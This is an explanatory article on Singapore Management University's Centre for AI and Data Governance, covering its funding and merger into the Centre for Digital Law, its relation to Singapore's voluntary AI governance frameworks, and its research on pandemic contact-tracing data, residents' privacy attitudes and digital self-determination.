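# Singapore Management University's Centre for AI and Data Governance

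## What was the Centre, who paid for it, and what is it now?

The Centre for AI & Data Governance (CAIDG) was a research centre in the law school of Singapore Management University (SMU). It opened in September 2018 with a government grant of S$4.5 million, and its researchers studied how law, ethics and public policy should deal with artificial intelligence and the data it uses. In 2024 the law school merged CAIDG with the Centre for Computational Law to form the Centre for Digital Law (CDL), which continues CAIDG's work under the same director.

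Three government bodies recur in the Centre's history. The National Research Foundation (NRF), a department of the Prime Minister's Office, is Singapore's main public funder of research. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates and promotes the country's digital economy. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which is part of IMDA, enforces the data protection law. Much of what IMDA and the PDPC issue on AI is soft law, meaning rules such as guidelines and voluntary codes that aim to influence conduct but are not legally binding. Legal scholars also call this quasi-regulation. In July 2026, for example, the PDPC issued guidelines on the use of personal data in generative AI, according to Singapore Business Review's *PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development* (2026).

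### From the call for proposals to the launch

The idea for the Centre came from the government. On 5 January 2018 NRF and IMDA invited Singapore's universities and public research institutes to bid for a Research Programme on the Governance of AI and Data Use. As OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, reported, the programme had three aims:

- to promote new thinking and practice in AI and data policy;
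- to inform the making of such policy in Singapore, through publications and through events with interested parties;
- to establish Singapore as a global thought leader in the field.

From the start, the brief thus included policy influence and national reputation as well as research. The funders expected AI to raise productivity, but acknowledged public worry about job losses and the ethics of commercial AI, and wanted the programme to help build public confidence.

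The call also required the host university to appoint a management team from its own faculty. Senior officials from agencies such as NRF and IMDA would form an executive committee, advised by an outside panel of experts from government, business and the legal profession. Agencies with a direct interest in Singapore's AI policy therefore had a formal role in running a programme meant to study that policy, although the dean of SMU's law school, Goh Yihan, also joined the committee.

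SMU won the competition. On 5 June 2018, the Minister for Communications and Information, S Iswaran, announced the award of S$4.5 million over five years. Singapore Management University (2018) described it as the largest research grant its law school had received since opening in 2007. The money came from an NRF budget line, the Smart Systems Strategic Research Programme, according to SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Research Programme on the Governance of AI and Data Use (RPGAIDU)*. IMDA administered it.

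The Centre launched on 24 September 2018. In its announcement, Singapore Management University (2018) said the Centre would support the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which the government had set up that June. Yeong Zee Kin, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, moderated the opening panel, and Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, spoke on it. The Centre began with five institutional partners, including Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the Centre for Commercial Law Studies at Queen Mary University of London. Its sixteen-member expert panel had eight people from companies and law firms (two of them from Microsoft), six academics and two senior civil servants.

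Sources give two founding dates for the Centre, 2018 and 2019. SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance's *About*, a page on the Centre's own website from August 2023, gives 2019 but also includes the phrase "five years on", which fits 2018 better. The law school's yearbook gives 2018.

### Three streams and eight projects

The Centre divided its first five years of work into three streams. AI and Society covered trust, privacy and jobs. AI and Industry covered transport, dispute resolution and finance, and AI and Commercialisation covered intellectual property and cross-border trade. A fuller plan, SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance's *Research Programme*, went online three days before the launch and listed what each project should produce. (It was evidently a hasty document. Its text counts seven projects where its table has eight, and the outputs for dispute resolution and for fintech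 stand in each other's rows.)

| Stream | Project | Planned output |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Society | Trustworthy AI | Advice on whether regulators should control design to stop it manipulating trust; best practices for organisations whose AI makes decisions affecting the public |
| AI and Society | Privacy and data protection | A synthesis of regional rules on big data; advice on health records and cybersecurity; a paper on how Singapore society values privacy |
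| AI and Society | Transforming labour force | Advice on market-based regulatory tools |
| AI and Industry | Automated and connected vehicles | A paper on existing vehicle rules; trial instructions for drafting new transport legislation |
| AI and Industry | Dispute resolution | A paper on AI and access to justice; advice on rules and ethics for online dispute resolution |
| AI and Industry | Fintech | A paper on credit scoring and financial exclusion; advice on rules and ethics for fintech |
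| AI and Commercialisation | Intellectual property and AI | Advice on whether AI's involvement calls for a change in the law; a comparison of several Asian countries |
| AI and Commercialisation | Data-logistics and transnational commerce | Proposals for trade rules that suit global supply chains; work on international taxation |

The Centre also planned a set of academic papers on legal liability, regulatory frameworks and ethics, as a common foundation for the projects on vehicles and dispute resolution. It planned a pilot study with Queen Mary for the work on trustworthy AI. Almost everything on the list is a policy recommendation or a background paper. The Centre did not plan to build an AI system in any of the projects, which is the main difference between it and the centre it later merged with.

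### Three directors

Goh Yihan, the dean who had led the bid, was the Centre's first director. Goh described it mainly as meeting a national need, through research that would be useful to government and industry and would feed into the law school's teaching.

Mark Findlay, deputy director from the launch, took over on 1 January 2020. Findlay came from criminology and had directed the Institute of Criminology at the University of Sydney for many years (Edinburgh Law School, *Professor Mark Findlay*). Under Findlay the Centre paid more attention to the people on whom AI is used. It published on the use of personal data in controlling COVID-19, and in June 2021 it started AI in Community, an initiative that Singapore Management University (2021) presented as a way to get designers to build AI with communities in mind. When Findlay's term ended, Lee Pey Woan, by then dean, wrote to the Centre's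 partners in *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship*, crediting Findlay with driving the research direction and founding the AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia. Findlay stayed on as a research fellow until the end of 2023.

Jason Grant Allen became director on 1 January 2023. He had been a senior research fellow at the Humboldt University of Berlin and a founding partner of Stirling & Rose, an Australian technology law firm. By August 2023 the Centre had replaced its original streams with data governance, emerging technology regulation, and digital law. The new titles dropped the word AI, which had appeared in all the old ones. The Centre said its first five years had shown how much AI matters to emerging technology in general, and how much depends on the setting in which people deploy it. AI had become one subject within a wider field of technology law, and "digital law" soon became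 the name of the whole centre.

### The merger

The yearbook of the SMU Yong Pung How School of Law (the law school's name since 2021) dates the merger to 2024, and Singapore Management University (2026) gives the same year for CDL's launch. The old name may have lasted until late that year, since the yearbook lists the Centre, not CDL, as a co-organiser of a forum on the digital economy in November 2024.

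It is less clear why the school merged the two centres. SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Research* comes closest to giving a reason when it says that CDL "consolidates and builds on" the work of both. Funding may have been a factor, because the Centre's five-year grant dated from June 2018, so its planned term was over, and the other centre's five-year grant was due to end around 2025. This is inferred from the dates, and the school has not given it as the explanation.

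The Centre for Computational Law was the younger of the two. In March 2020 Singapore Management University (2020) announced that NRF had awarded it S$15 million over five years, more than three times the Centre's grant, and that it would open in April with Lim How Khang as director. The Global Legal Post's *Singapore government commits $11m to fund legal tech research programme* noted that the National University of Singapore had just launched its own technology law centre.

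The S$15 million was for L4, a domain-specific programming language, meaning one designed for a single kind of task, in this case writing laws, contracts and other rules. A person has to read an ordinary statute or contract to work out who must do what, and by when. Once someone has written the same rules in L4, a computer can apply them to a set of facts or check whether a course of action complies with them. The university spoke of "smart" contracts and "smart" statutes, and hoped for cheaper legal services and wider access to justice. Wong Meng Weng, who had co-founded the legal technology company Legalese, led the research.

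One of the team's papers defines what statements in L4 about duties and deadlines mean, precisely enough for a machine to execute them. Others turn traffic rules, including Queensland's rules on overtaking, into a form that an autonomous vehicle can follow. The SMU Centre for Digital Law now lists these papers under its own name, in the same series as the Centre's work on open banking and on personal data during the pandemic. To tell which of the two centres produced an older paper, readers have to check its authors and funding.

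### The Centre for Digital Law

Allen directs CDL, with Liu Han-Wei as deputy. Its research has three clusters: digital economy, digital society and digital government. A Computational Law & LegalTech Lab works across all three and continues the technical side of the Centre for Computational Law, running surveys, experiments and simulations and building tools. The yearbook adds themes that cut across the clusters: AI and emerging technology; digital sovereignty and geoeconomics; and demographic change and the climate transition. According to SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Research Clusters*, many projects belong to more than one cluster, and the projects share an interest in the "operational end" of governance, where people turn abstract principles into working rules.

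The state paid to set up both earlier centres. CDL still works closely with the state but has also sought out companies and private donors, as SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Projects* and the yearbook show.

| Supporter | What it supported |
|---|---|
| NRF, with IMDA | The Centre's founding programme, S$4.5 million over five years from 2018 |
| NRF | The Centre for Computational Law's programme, S$15 million over five years from 2020 |
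| Ministry of Law | An open legal database, three years from November 2025; earlier, a joint symposium on online harms |
| AI Singapore, the national AI programme | A project on language models for governance problems specific to Singapore |
| Google | A colloquium on AI and intellectual property in the Asia-Pacific |
| Microsoft | The SMU-Microsoft Asian Dialogues on AI Governance |
| GovInsider, a publication on government technology | The first contribution to CDL's Discovery Research Fund, for work on smart city infrastructure |
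| The family of the late Chief Justice Yong Pung How | Fellowships, including one at CDL for a study of "super apps" and finance |

The university published the size of both NRF grants, but CDL's project list doesn't give amounts for the corporate support. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems of the kind CDL studies, so readers have reason to want those figures, though sponsorship alone isn't evidence that a given paper is biased. CDL has also been setting up an Industry Alliance, whose members will support an annual conference and attend closed-door meetings with observers from government and civil society.

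The largest current project with a public timetable is the Singapore Open Legal Informatics Database, which Singapore Management University (2025) describes as the country's first open empirical legal database. It is meant to give researchers anywhere free access to machine-readable data on court decisions, statutes, legal scholarship and the structure of the courts. Jerrold Soh leads it with Dirk Hartung. They planned an early version for the last quarter of 2026 and the full public launch for the first quarter of 2028. Researchers could use the data to study how Singapore's courts behave, and companies could use it to build and test legal AI. In a related study, CDL examines whether language models can anonymise court decisions reliably enough for the judiciary to share more of them.

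CDL's best-known event so far is the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), the main academic meeting in its field since 1987. CDL hosted the 21st ICAIL from 8 to 12 June 2026, the first in Asia, and more than 250 people came, according to SMU Centre for Digital Law's *21st International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL 2026)* (2026). The programme drew on both of CDL's parent centres. Justice Aidan Xu of Singapore's High Court spoke on the responsible use of AI in courts. Ken Satoh, who directs Japan's Center for Juris-Informatics, described a system in which a language model extracts rules and facts from text and a separate program in the logic language PROLOG does the legal reasoning, so a person can follow each step.

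The Centre holds many of its other events with companies and public bodies. Alibaba co-hosted a seminar on intellectual property in August 2025 (SMU Centre for Digital Law, *Intellectual Property in Trade and Digital Commerce*, 2025) and another on copyright during Singapore's IP Week in 2026. The SMU Centre for Digital Law's 2026 events list includes a Meta roundtable on responsible AI in July and a September workshop with IMDA on chatbots that people use for companionship. IMDA had helped to found the Centre eight years earlier.

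CDL has also added partners abroad. In March 2025 SMU signed an agreement on joint events and research with the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank on data protection. According to the think tank's announcement, the two had already collaborated informally for several years. CDL works with Stanford's CodeX centre on insurance contracts that a computer can process. This work directly continues the L4 research. CDL's newest unit is less closely related to AI governance. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *United Nations University Hub* describes a group under Pasha Hsieh that will study how regional agreements in Asia deal with climate policy and digital trade together. The group's agenda includes the energy use of AI systems, and its launch conference is planned for December 2026.

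## How is the Centre tied to Singapore's AI governance frameworks, and how does it judge them?

On 5 June 2018, the day the government awarded SMU the grant, IMDA announced three linked initiatives on AI governance, set out in its *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018): the Centre's research programme, an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, and a discussion paper in which the PDPC sketched a governance framework for companies. The Council would use the paper to frame its deliberations, and the research programme would support the Council and inform discussion in government and industry.

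V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, chaired the Council. IMDA (2018) announced its full membership of eleven that August. They came from international AI companies such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, local companies keen to use AI, and groups that represent social and consumer interests. The members were to help the government develop ethics standards and write guidelines and codes of practice for companies to adopt voluntarily, and to help IMDA consult company ethics boards, consumer representatives and investors.

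### The Model Framework

The PDPC's discussion paper became IMDA and PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), which Singapore launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January that year. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI at scale, in any sector and with any type of AI. Its first principle is that decisions organisations make with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair. Its second is that AI should be "human-centric", meaning that its design and use should put people's well-being and safety first. The PDPC accepted that no organisation can achieve perfect explainability or fairness, but expected organisations to come as close as they can.

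The practical advice covers four areas:

- **Internal governance.** The organisation makes particular staff or departments responsible for each stage of deployment, trains them, and brings AI into its existing risk controls.
- **Decision-making.** It weighs its commercial aims against the risks to individuals, and decides how far a person should take part in the decisions. The more likely and more severe the harm, the greater the case for human involvement.
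- **Operations.** It keeps records of where its data came from, looks for bias in the data, and monitors and updates its models.
- **Customer relations.** It tells customers that it uses AI and gives them a way to ask questions and correct their data. It also considers whether to let them opt out, or ask a person to review an important automated decision.

For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it will reconsider if given more evidence of creditworthiness. An organisation that follows the framework must still obey existing law, but it can point to its efforts as evidence of responsible practice. It should consider not using AI if using it ethically would cost more than the expected benefit.

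The PDPC left legal liability, intellectual property and social effects, such as those on jobs, competition and access to AI, out of the framework. It wrote in paragraph 1.2(c) that these would "be explored separately" through the Centre "or other relevant forums". This is the most direct link between the Centre and the framework. The Centre's original research plan already covered liability, intellectual property and jobs. Courts and Parliament decide who pays for harm and who owns a work, so voluntary guidance can do little about these questions, and the Centre therefore received some of those most likely to need binding law.

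A year later, the commitment was weaker in the second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), which states that the same subjects "can be" explored through "platforms such as" the Centre.

### From the second edition to AI agents

The second edition kept the two principles and the four areas but renamed two of the areas. "Customer relationship management" became "stakeholder interaction and communication", which also covers an organisation's own staff. The PDPC added examples from companies and advice on making AI systems robust, reproducible and open to audit. It also replaced the bank loan, its 2019 example of a decision with less impact on the individual than a medical diagnosis, with a product recommendation in 2020. IMDA and the PDPC worked with the World Economic Forum to publish a guide that organisations can use to compare their practices with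 the framework.

In 2022 IMDA and the PDPC launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems against governance principles. According to IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024), it combines technical tests of a model with checks on the company's processes. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) explains that a company runs the toolkit in its own computing environment. IMDA designed AI Verify to be consistent with several sets of principles, including those of Singapore, the European Union and the OECD, so that a company can use it across several countries. The toolkit sets no ethical standards of its own. In June 2023 IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, whose members come from industry, to look after the toolkit and develop others.

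The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA completed the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* in May 2024. It has nine parts: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where material came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. While the 2019 framework was for organisations that deploy AI, this one also covers model developers, cloud providers and policymakers.

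Here the foundation and IMDA took up some of the subjects that the PDPC had left to the Centre in 2019. On liability, they proposed dividing responsibility according to how much control each party has over a system. They also suggested that governments update their laws and study no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame. On copyright, they described the dispute over training data without taking a side, and recommended open dialogue. They also called for retraining workers and redesigning jobs.

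The newest framework covers AI agents, systems that plan and take actions for a user, such as changing a customer database or making a payment. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced it on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should limit what an agent can do and which tools and data it can reach, and set checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. They should also test and control agents throughout their working life, and train the people who use them. IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists several additions, including advice on groups of agents, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much once it has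 worked well for a while.

### What the Centre contributed

The Centre was supposed to inform this work, so one would expect to find its name among the contributors. It isn't there.

| Document | Contributors credited | The Centre or CDL |
|---|---|---|
| Model Framework, 2019 | 19 companies and industry bodies | In paragraph 1.2(c) only |
| Model Framework, 2020 | 38 organisations, mostly companies | In paragraph 1.2(c) only |
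| Generative AI framework, 2024 | Companies, public bodies, associations and individuals | Absent |
| Agentic AI framework, January 2026 | Government agencies and private organisations, according to MDDI | Absent from the announcement |
| Agentic AI framework, May 2026 | More than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) | Absent from MLex's summary |

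(The 2024 list does include a "Centre for AI and Digital Policy", but that is a different organisation.)

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier years because it comes from an announcement and a news summary, not a full list of contributors. The lists also don't rule out informal influence. In the foreword to the first edition, the minister wrote that the authorities had consulted academics but thanked none by name. The Centre's assigned role was to support the Advisory Council, and advice given that way might not appear in any public record. It is reasonable to suppose that the Centre had some influence on the frameworks, but these documents don't show any.

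The Centre's link to a related document is better documented. In July 2023 the PDPC published draft guidelines on how the Personal Data Protection Act applies to AI systems that make decisions or recommendations. The Centre replied on 30 August with a ten-page letter (SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance, 2023). Florian Gamper, a research associate, led the drafting.

The Act generally requires an organisation to get a person's consent before using their personal data, but the PDPC's draft directed AI developers to two exceptions. The business improvement exception lets a company use personal data to improve its own products, and share the data within its corporate group. The Centre pointed out that hospitals under separate ownership couldn't rely on this exception to train a system together, and that it favours large companies that already hold a lot of data. The research exception allows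 unrelated companies to share data, but only where there is a clear public benefit. The Centre thought this test was hard to apply to commercial AI, since almost any new product benefits somebody. It asked for guidance on the legitimate interests exception, which lets an organisation go ahead without consent if its interests, or someone else's, outweigh any adverse effect on the individual.

The Centre also warned that readers of the draft might think the Act already requires AI systems to be fair and transparent and to have human oversight. The Act imposes no such general duty, though the Centre said it would strongly support one. As a longer-term solution, it recommended that Parliament amend the Act to add an exception for AI training, modelled on the one for computational data analysis in Singapore's copyright law. Under this exception, companies wouldn't need consent to train AI on personal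 data, but might have to notify people they were doing so.

The PDPC received seven responses. In its *Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024), it agreed to add guidance on legitimate interests after a request that it didn't attribute to anyone. The Centre had made this request and may well have prompted the change, but another respondent could have asked for the same thing. The PDPC gave fraud detection as its example, which is quite different from the joint training of AI that the Centre had in mind. The Centre had also doubted whether the practices recommended for service providers followed from those providers' limited duties under the Act. The PDPC kept its position on this point, answering similar feedback by saying that the practices help to protect data.

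The PDPC did not adopt the proposed exception for AI training. The exception was also absent from the *Addendum to Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024), which the PDPC issued a month later because of complaints that it had passed over some of the feedback. The 2024 generative AI framework cites the finished guidelines as an example of how a regulator can clarify existing data law for AI developers.

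The Centre and the Ministry of Law also jointly held the Online Harms Symposium in 2023, on how the law should deal with harmful conduct online. In November 2025 Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which gives victims new grounds to sue and provides for a commission that can order platforms to act against harmful content. The symposium may have influenced the Act, but the order of events doesn't establish that. The ministry may already have been considering legislation when it co-hosted the symposium, and the government also held a public consultation in late 2024.

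### How its researchers judge the frameworks

The Centre first assessed the Model Framework less than six months after its launch, in a speech that Goh Yihan, then the Centre's director, gave at a conference in Tokyo. Two of the Centre's research associates, Remolina and Seah, wrote the text, *How to address the AI Governance discussion?* (2019). They approved of the framework because they thought AI was too new for firm rules, and that by working with companies the government would learn enough about the technology to write rules later if needed. They also thought companies had an incentive to take part, because customers who understand how a company uses AI are more likely to accept it.

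The speech has limited weight as an evaluation. Its account of the framework's origins repeats the minister's foreword almost word for word, and its case study of a company that predicts hospital bills closely follows the PDPC's annex. The Centre's director also mentions a prize from a United Nations forum for Singapore's work on AI governance. The prize recognised all three of the 2018 initiatives, including the Centre, so the director was partly praising the Centre itself.

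The last part of the speech is more critical and raises three problems that the framework might not solve. The first is data security. Hackers had recently taken the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, Singapore's largest healthcare group, and an inquiry found that they had exploited weaknesses the organisation might have fixed beforehand. The Model Framework expressly excludes catastrophic failures caused by cyber-attacks. The second problem is participation. The government had opened up data from some 70 agencies, but few individuals have the skills to use it. In a trial of smart homes, some elderly residents put towels over the sensors because they disliked being treated as vulnerable. Third, Remolina and Seah said that people can misuse AI however good the governance framework is, and that good governance can't settle larger questions such as how people in an ageing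 society should live.

Six years later, Allen wrote a more detailed account with Jane Loo, of CDL, and Jose Luis Luna Campoverde, a CDL affiliate from SMU's computing school. They describe approaches ranging from industry self-regulation to direct regulation by law, and place Singapore between the two, under quasi-regulation.

They give several reasons why a voluntary framework might suit a small state. Singapore imports most of its technology, and the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI in different ways, so a strict Singaporean law could conflict with one or more of theirs. A voluntary framework avoids this and gives Singapore a chance to lead other small and medium-sized countries in the same position. The approach also has some legal backing. People harmed by AI can still sue in contract or tort, data protection law still applies, and the government can legislate quickly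 if a scandal calls for it.

Their main doubt is about accountability. They ask whether voluntary compliance will give enough protection as AI spreads, especially against misinformation and loss of privacy from generative AI, and suggest that Singapore might benefit from stronger, more enforceable measures. They also question the frameworks' design. The PDPC had presented the Model Framework as general and open to updating, so the need for a separate document on generative AI "somewhat undermines" its generality. They caution that the approach may not work in other Southeast Asian countries, which have different institutions and resources.

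Allen and colleagues compare Singapore with other jurisdictions using a 2024 study whose lead author appears to be Luna Campoverde. The study identified 15 processes involved in governing generative AI, from developing a model to controlling what happens to its output, and examined how well official documents in six jurisdictions cover them. The EU and the US had more comprehensive coverage. Singapore did well on testing models and on ethical design, and was the only one of the six to deal fully with toxic output. But it only partly covered five processes and had significant gaps in five others, including users' rights and control.

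Allen and colleagues put "Managing Distribution & Access Control" both among the partly covered processes and among those with significant gaps. The two groups are supposed to be separate, so at least one of the lists contains a mistake. The study also measured what governments had written down rather than what companies do, so a country could score well even if nobody followed its guidance.

### Could the Centre criticise its funder?

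IMDA writes the frameworks that the Centre's researchers assess. It also co-funded and administered the Centre's programme, and its officials were to sit on the executive committee. IMDA counts the Centre among its governance initiatives and describes it as set up "under the administration of IMDA". The programme's aims in 2018 included papers that would "showcase Singapore's thought leadership". Allen and colleagues mention that IMDA both regulates and promotes the digital economy, but they see this dual role mainly as helping government and industry reach consensus. They don't discuss whether the two duties might conflict.

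Allen and colleagues take their definition of quasi-regulation from a forthcoming work by Soh, Lim and Yeong. Yeong appears to be Yeong Zee Kin, the official from the regulator, IMDA, who moderated the panel at the Centre's launch.

The Centre's researchers also published criticism. In 2023 the Centre told the PDPC, which is part of IMDA, that the PDPC's draft could mislead readers about the law and that amending the Act would work better than issuing guidelines. In 2025 the Centre's director questioned in print whether voluntary rules would be enough. Other papers from the Centre dealt with community-centred auditing and the use of personal data during the pandemic. The documents discussed here contain no sign that IMDA blocked or altered a paper.

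The Centre's most favourable assessment was the 2019 speech, from its first year. Its 2023 letter to the PDPC came as the five-year programme was ending, and the 2025 paper had funding from the Ministry of Education, not IMDA. The criticism also stays within the government's general approach. Allen and colleagues want more accountability added to the voluntary model, and don't call for a general AI law to replace it. In the 2023 letter, the Centre was in one respect friendlier to AI developers than the PDPC was, since it wanted to let them train on personal data without consent. The researchers were evidently free to disagree with IMDA on particular points. Whether they would have published a case against the voluntary approach as a whole is harder to tell, because they don't make one in any of these assessments.

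## What did its research find about trust, surveillance and personal data?

Most of the Centre's work on these subjects is legal and ethical argument. Its researchers proposed new institutions and ways of managing data, and usually took their facts from other people's studies. The clearest exception is a survey of how Singapore residents felt about the government and companies collecting data about them. Much of the work dates from 2020 to 2022, when Mark Findlay was director and Singapore was recording people's movements and contacts to control COVID-19.

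### Personal data in the pandemic

Singapore had two main digital contact-tracing systems. TraceTogether, a phone app and later also a token, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. SafeEntry recorded people's identities when they checked in at shops, workplaces and other premises, and by May 2020 it covered more than 16,000 venues.

That month the Centre published two papers on systems of this kind. In the first, Findlay and three colleagues argued that mass surveillance could harm people's dignity and civil liberties well after the pandemic, according to SMU Centre for Digital Law's *COVID 19 Responses* (2024). The second was about regulation. Findlay and Remolina (2020), in *Regulating Personal Data Usage in COVID-19 Control Conditions*, accepted that governments might need intrusive technology for a time, provided that it worked. But nobody could say when the crisis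 would end, and they expected politicians to decide that partly on political and economic grounds. They therefore wanted safeguards in place while governments were still rolling the systems out, and proposed three kinds of institution:

- A COVID Personal Data Commissioner, preferably independent and with statutory powers, would hear complaints, rule on requests for access to the data, and license the technologies and databases. It would also handle requirements on when data must expire.
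- An enforced self-regulation unit for each technology would run it responsibly and eventually shut it down. Under enforced self-regulation, an organisation writes its own rules and an independent regulator, here the Commissioner, makes sure that it follows them.
- Civil society initiatives would give lasting support to the volunteer groups that had formed during the pandemic, so that strict data protection did not weaken disease control.

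Findlay and Remolina also wanted "sunset" triggers built into the technology, so that data would expire automatically once the emergency ended. They compared this to the way criminal records lapse after a set time in some countries. They wanted firewalls to stop agencies from pooling databases, and they wanted any state surveillance to be backed by specific legislation debated in parliament, not just general emergency powers.

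The researchers preferred a new commissioner because many data protection agencies have no authority over the government's own use of data. In Singapore, for example, the Personal Data Protection Act doesn't bind public agencies. To save money, they were willing to place the commissioner inside a permanent agency.

The proposal is less convincing on why governments and companies would give up data they had already collected. Findlay and Remolina suggested two motives, building public trust before the next pandemic and gaining a reputation for good practice, but admitted they were speculating. Neither motive would matter much to police investigating a serious crime.

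According to SafeEntry's website, only authorised officials would be able to access the data SafeEntry collected, and only for contact tracing. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Findlay and Remolina criticised the government for explaining only on a website that this data was stored centrally, but praised the health ministry's daily reports on infections.

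On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code, the general law on police powers. The government had previously assured the public that it would use the data only for contact tracing. After public criticism, Parliament passed a law in February that restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The law also covered SafeEntry and required agencies to delete the data once they no longer needed it for the pandemic.

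Parliament adopted two of Findlay and Remolina's proposals, specific legislation and a duty to delete data. It didn't create an independent commissioner, and it still let the police get data from the health database, which the firewalls were supposed to prevent. Their warning that governments would find other uses for pandemic data had come true within eight months. The public reaction is enough to explain the law, and there is no sign that the paper influenced it.

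The government was revising data protection law in 2020. In *Changes to the Singapore Personal Data Protection Act* (2020), Warren Chik, then the Centre's deputy director, explained that the amendment bill combined proposals from several years of consultations. He found no major amendment in it aimed at TraceTogether.

### What residents thought

Many Singaporeans worried about TraceTogether's effect on their privacy, despite their reputation for trusting their government. In *Gauging the Acceptance of Contact Tracing Technology*, Ong and Loo (2021) looked for an explanation in a survey they had carried out before the pandemic, which asked residents how concerned they were about the government, and about businesses, collecting various kinds of personal data.

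For most kinds of data, respondents were less concerned about the government than about businesses, but their concern about the government was still moderately high. Health history, location, and information about friends on social networks matter most for contact tracing. Concern about the government collecting these kinds of data rose with income, education, and how much respondents thought they were exposed to AI.

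The survey came too early to measure opinion of TraceTogether, and people may accept tracking in an emergency that they would dislike at other times. But the results suggest that the worry existed before the app, so the government could not have removed it just by fixing the app's design. The links with income and education are correlations and don't show what caused the concern. Ong and Loo (2021), in *Singapore residents attitudes to organisations' use of AI and data mining practices*, released a dataset from 2019 that probably comes from the same survey. NRF funded that work.

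Outside the Centre, the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, surveyed 1,537 residents online in April and May 2020 about possible pandemic measures. The New Paper reported that fewer than half agreed with phone tracking (*Less than half of residents agreeable to phone tracking to fight virus*, 2020). Yet by December more than 70 per cent of residents were using TraceTogether, according to Huang and colleagues (2022).

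This high uptake is poor evidence of trust, because the government was making TraceTogether compulsory for entry to many places. In *Rule of Law, Legitimacy, and Effective COVID-19 Control Technologies*, a June 2022 paper on the Centre's *Our Research* page, Jane Loo and Findlay argued that people's willingness to comply with such technology depends on whether they see the power behind it as legitimate or arbitrary. This is plausible, but Singapore's uptake figures can't confirm it, since people who distrusted the system often had to use it anyway. A better test would be whether people did things that officials couldn't easily enforce, such as keeping Bluetooth switched on after the minister's statement in January 2021.

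### Digital self-determination

The pandemic papers dealt mainly with limits on what governments do with data. In 2021 the Centre turned to a broader idea, digital self-determination, which holds that people should have a real say in how others use data about them. Germany's Constitutional Court had recognised a related right, informational self-determination, in 1983. Under that right, people can in principle decide whether to disclose their personal data and how others may use it.

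In *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination* (2021), Remolina and Findlay built a framework from existing theories of self-determination. It has five main parts. People should be able to oversee their sense of self online and to govern their data. Consent is central to data protection. People need protection against the misuse of their data, and the data should be accurate and authentic. The framework applies to communities as well as individuals, and ties people's rights to duties towards others.

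In *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination*, Findlay (2022) described data as essentially a set of messages between people. The "self" in digital self-determination is therefore a person with relationships, not just an individual guarding private information. "Determination" means making informed choices about data. People can do this only in what Findlay calls a safe digital space, where those who hold data are open about it and everyone involved has a duty to treat the others with respect.

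This differs from owning data. An owner can normally keep others out, or sell the data and have no further say in its use. But a record of a meal delivery concerns the rider, the customer, the restaurant and the platform, and it is hard to decide which of them should own it. Findlay avoids the question by asking what these parties owe one another. Findlay also expects this approach to bring more data sharing with fewer disputes, so it is not simply a stronger form of privacy.

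The difference between digital self-determination and consent is less clear-cut. A customer typically consents once, when signing up for a service, and may know nothing about what happens to the data later. Findlay notes that people can't withhold data from uses they have never heard of. Digital self-determination would keep them informed and involved after they first agree. Zhang (2021), in *Executive Summary for Workshop 1 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination*, went further and described the idea as a move away from debates about consent, seven months after Remolina and Findlay had made consent a cornerstone of it. The two accounts are compatible if consent is necessary but not enough, though the Centre could have said so more clearly.

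The Centre tried the idea out in workshops on open finance, an arrangement where customers let financial firms share data about them. At the first, in November 2021, the organisers asked participants to set aside their usual assumptions about access to data. The second dealt with obstacles. In *Executive Summary for Workshop 2 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination*, Zhang (2022) recorded the concern that open access might conflict with privacy, because leaks and unauthorised use make customers reluctant to share. Such discussions can expose problems with a proposal, but they can't show that it would benefit customers.

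### An example: a delivery rider's data

In *Data Imperialism* (2020), one of the Centre's papers on platform workers, Findlay and Seah argued that people who find jobs through an app can't see basic data that would show what their labour is worth, which makes it hard to argue for better pay or conditions. They also argued that these workers have no control over the personal data that platforms collect automatically. Platforms can make money from this data, whether it is used to predict traffic or to target individuals.

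Findlay and Seah proposed "information looping", in which software would return aggregated data to the people who produced it. They relied on existing research, including a report by Fairwork, a project that assesses working conditions on platforms. Only five of 120 platforms in that report had direct policies to raise workers' pay during the pandemic. More than half said they were supplying protective equipment, but workers reported that it often didn't reach them. A year later, Choo and Findlay examined how platform workers saw regulation, in *Platform Workers, Data Dominion and Challenges to Work-life Quality*. They also used secondary sources, and called the result a "suggestive snapshot".

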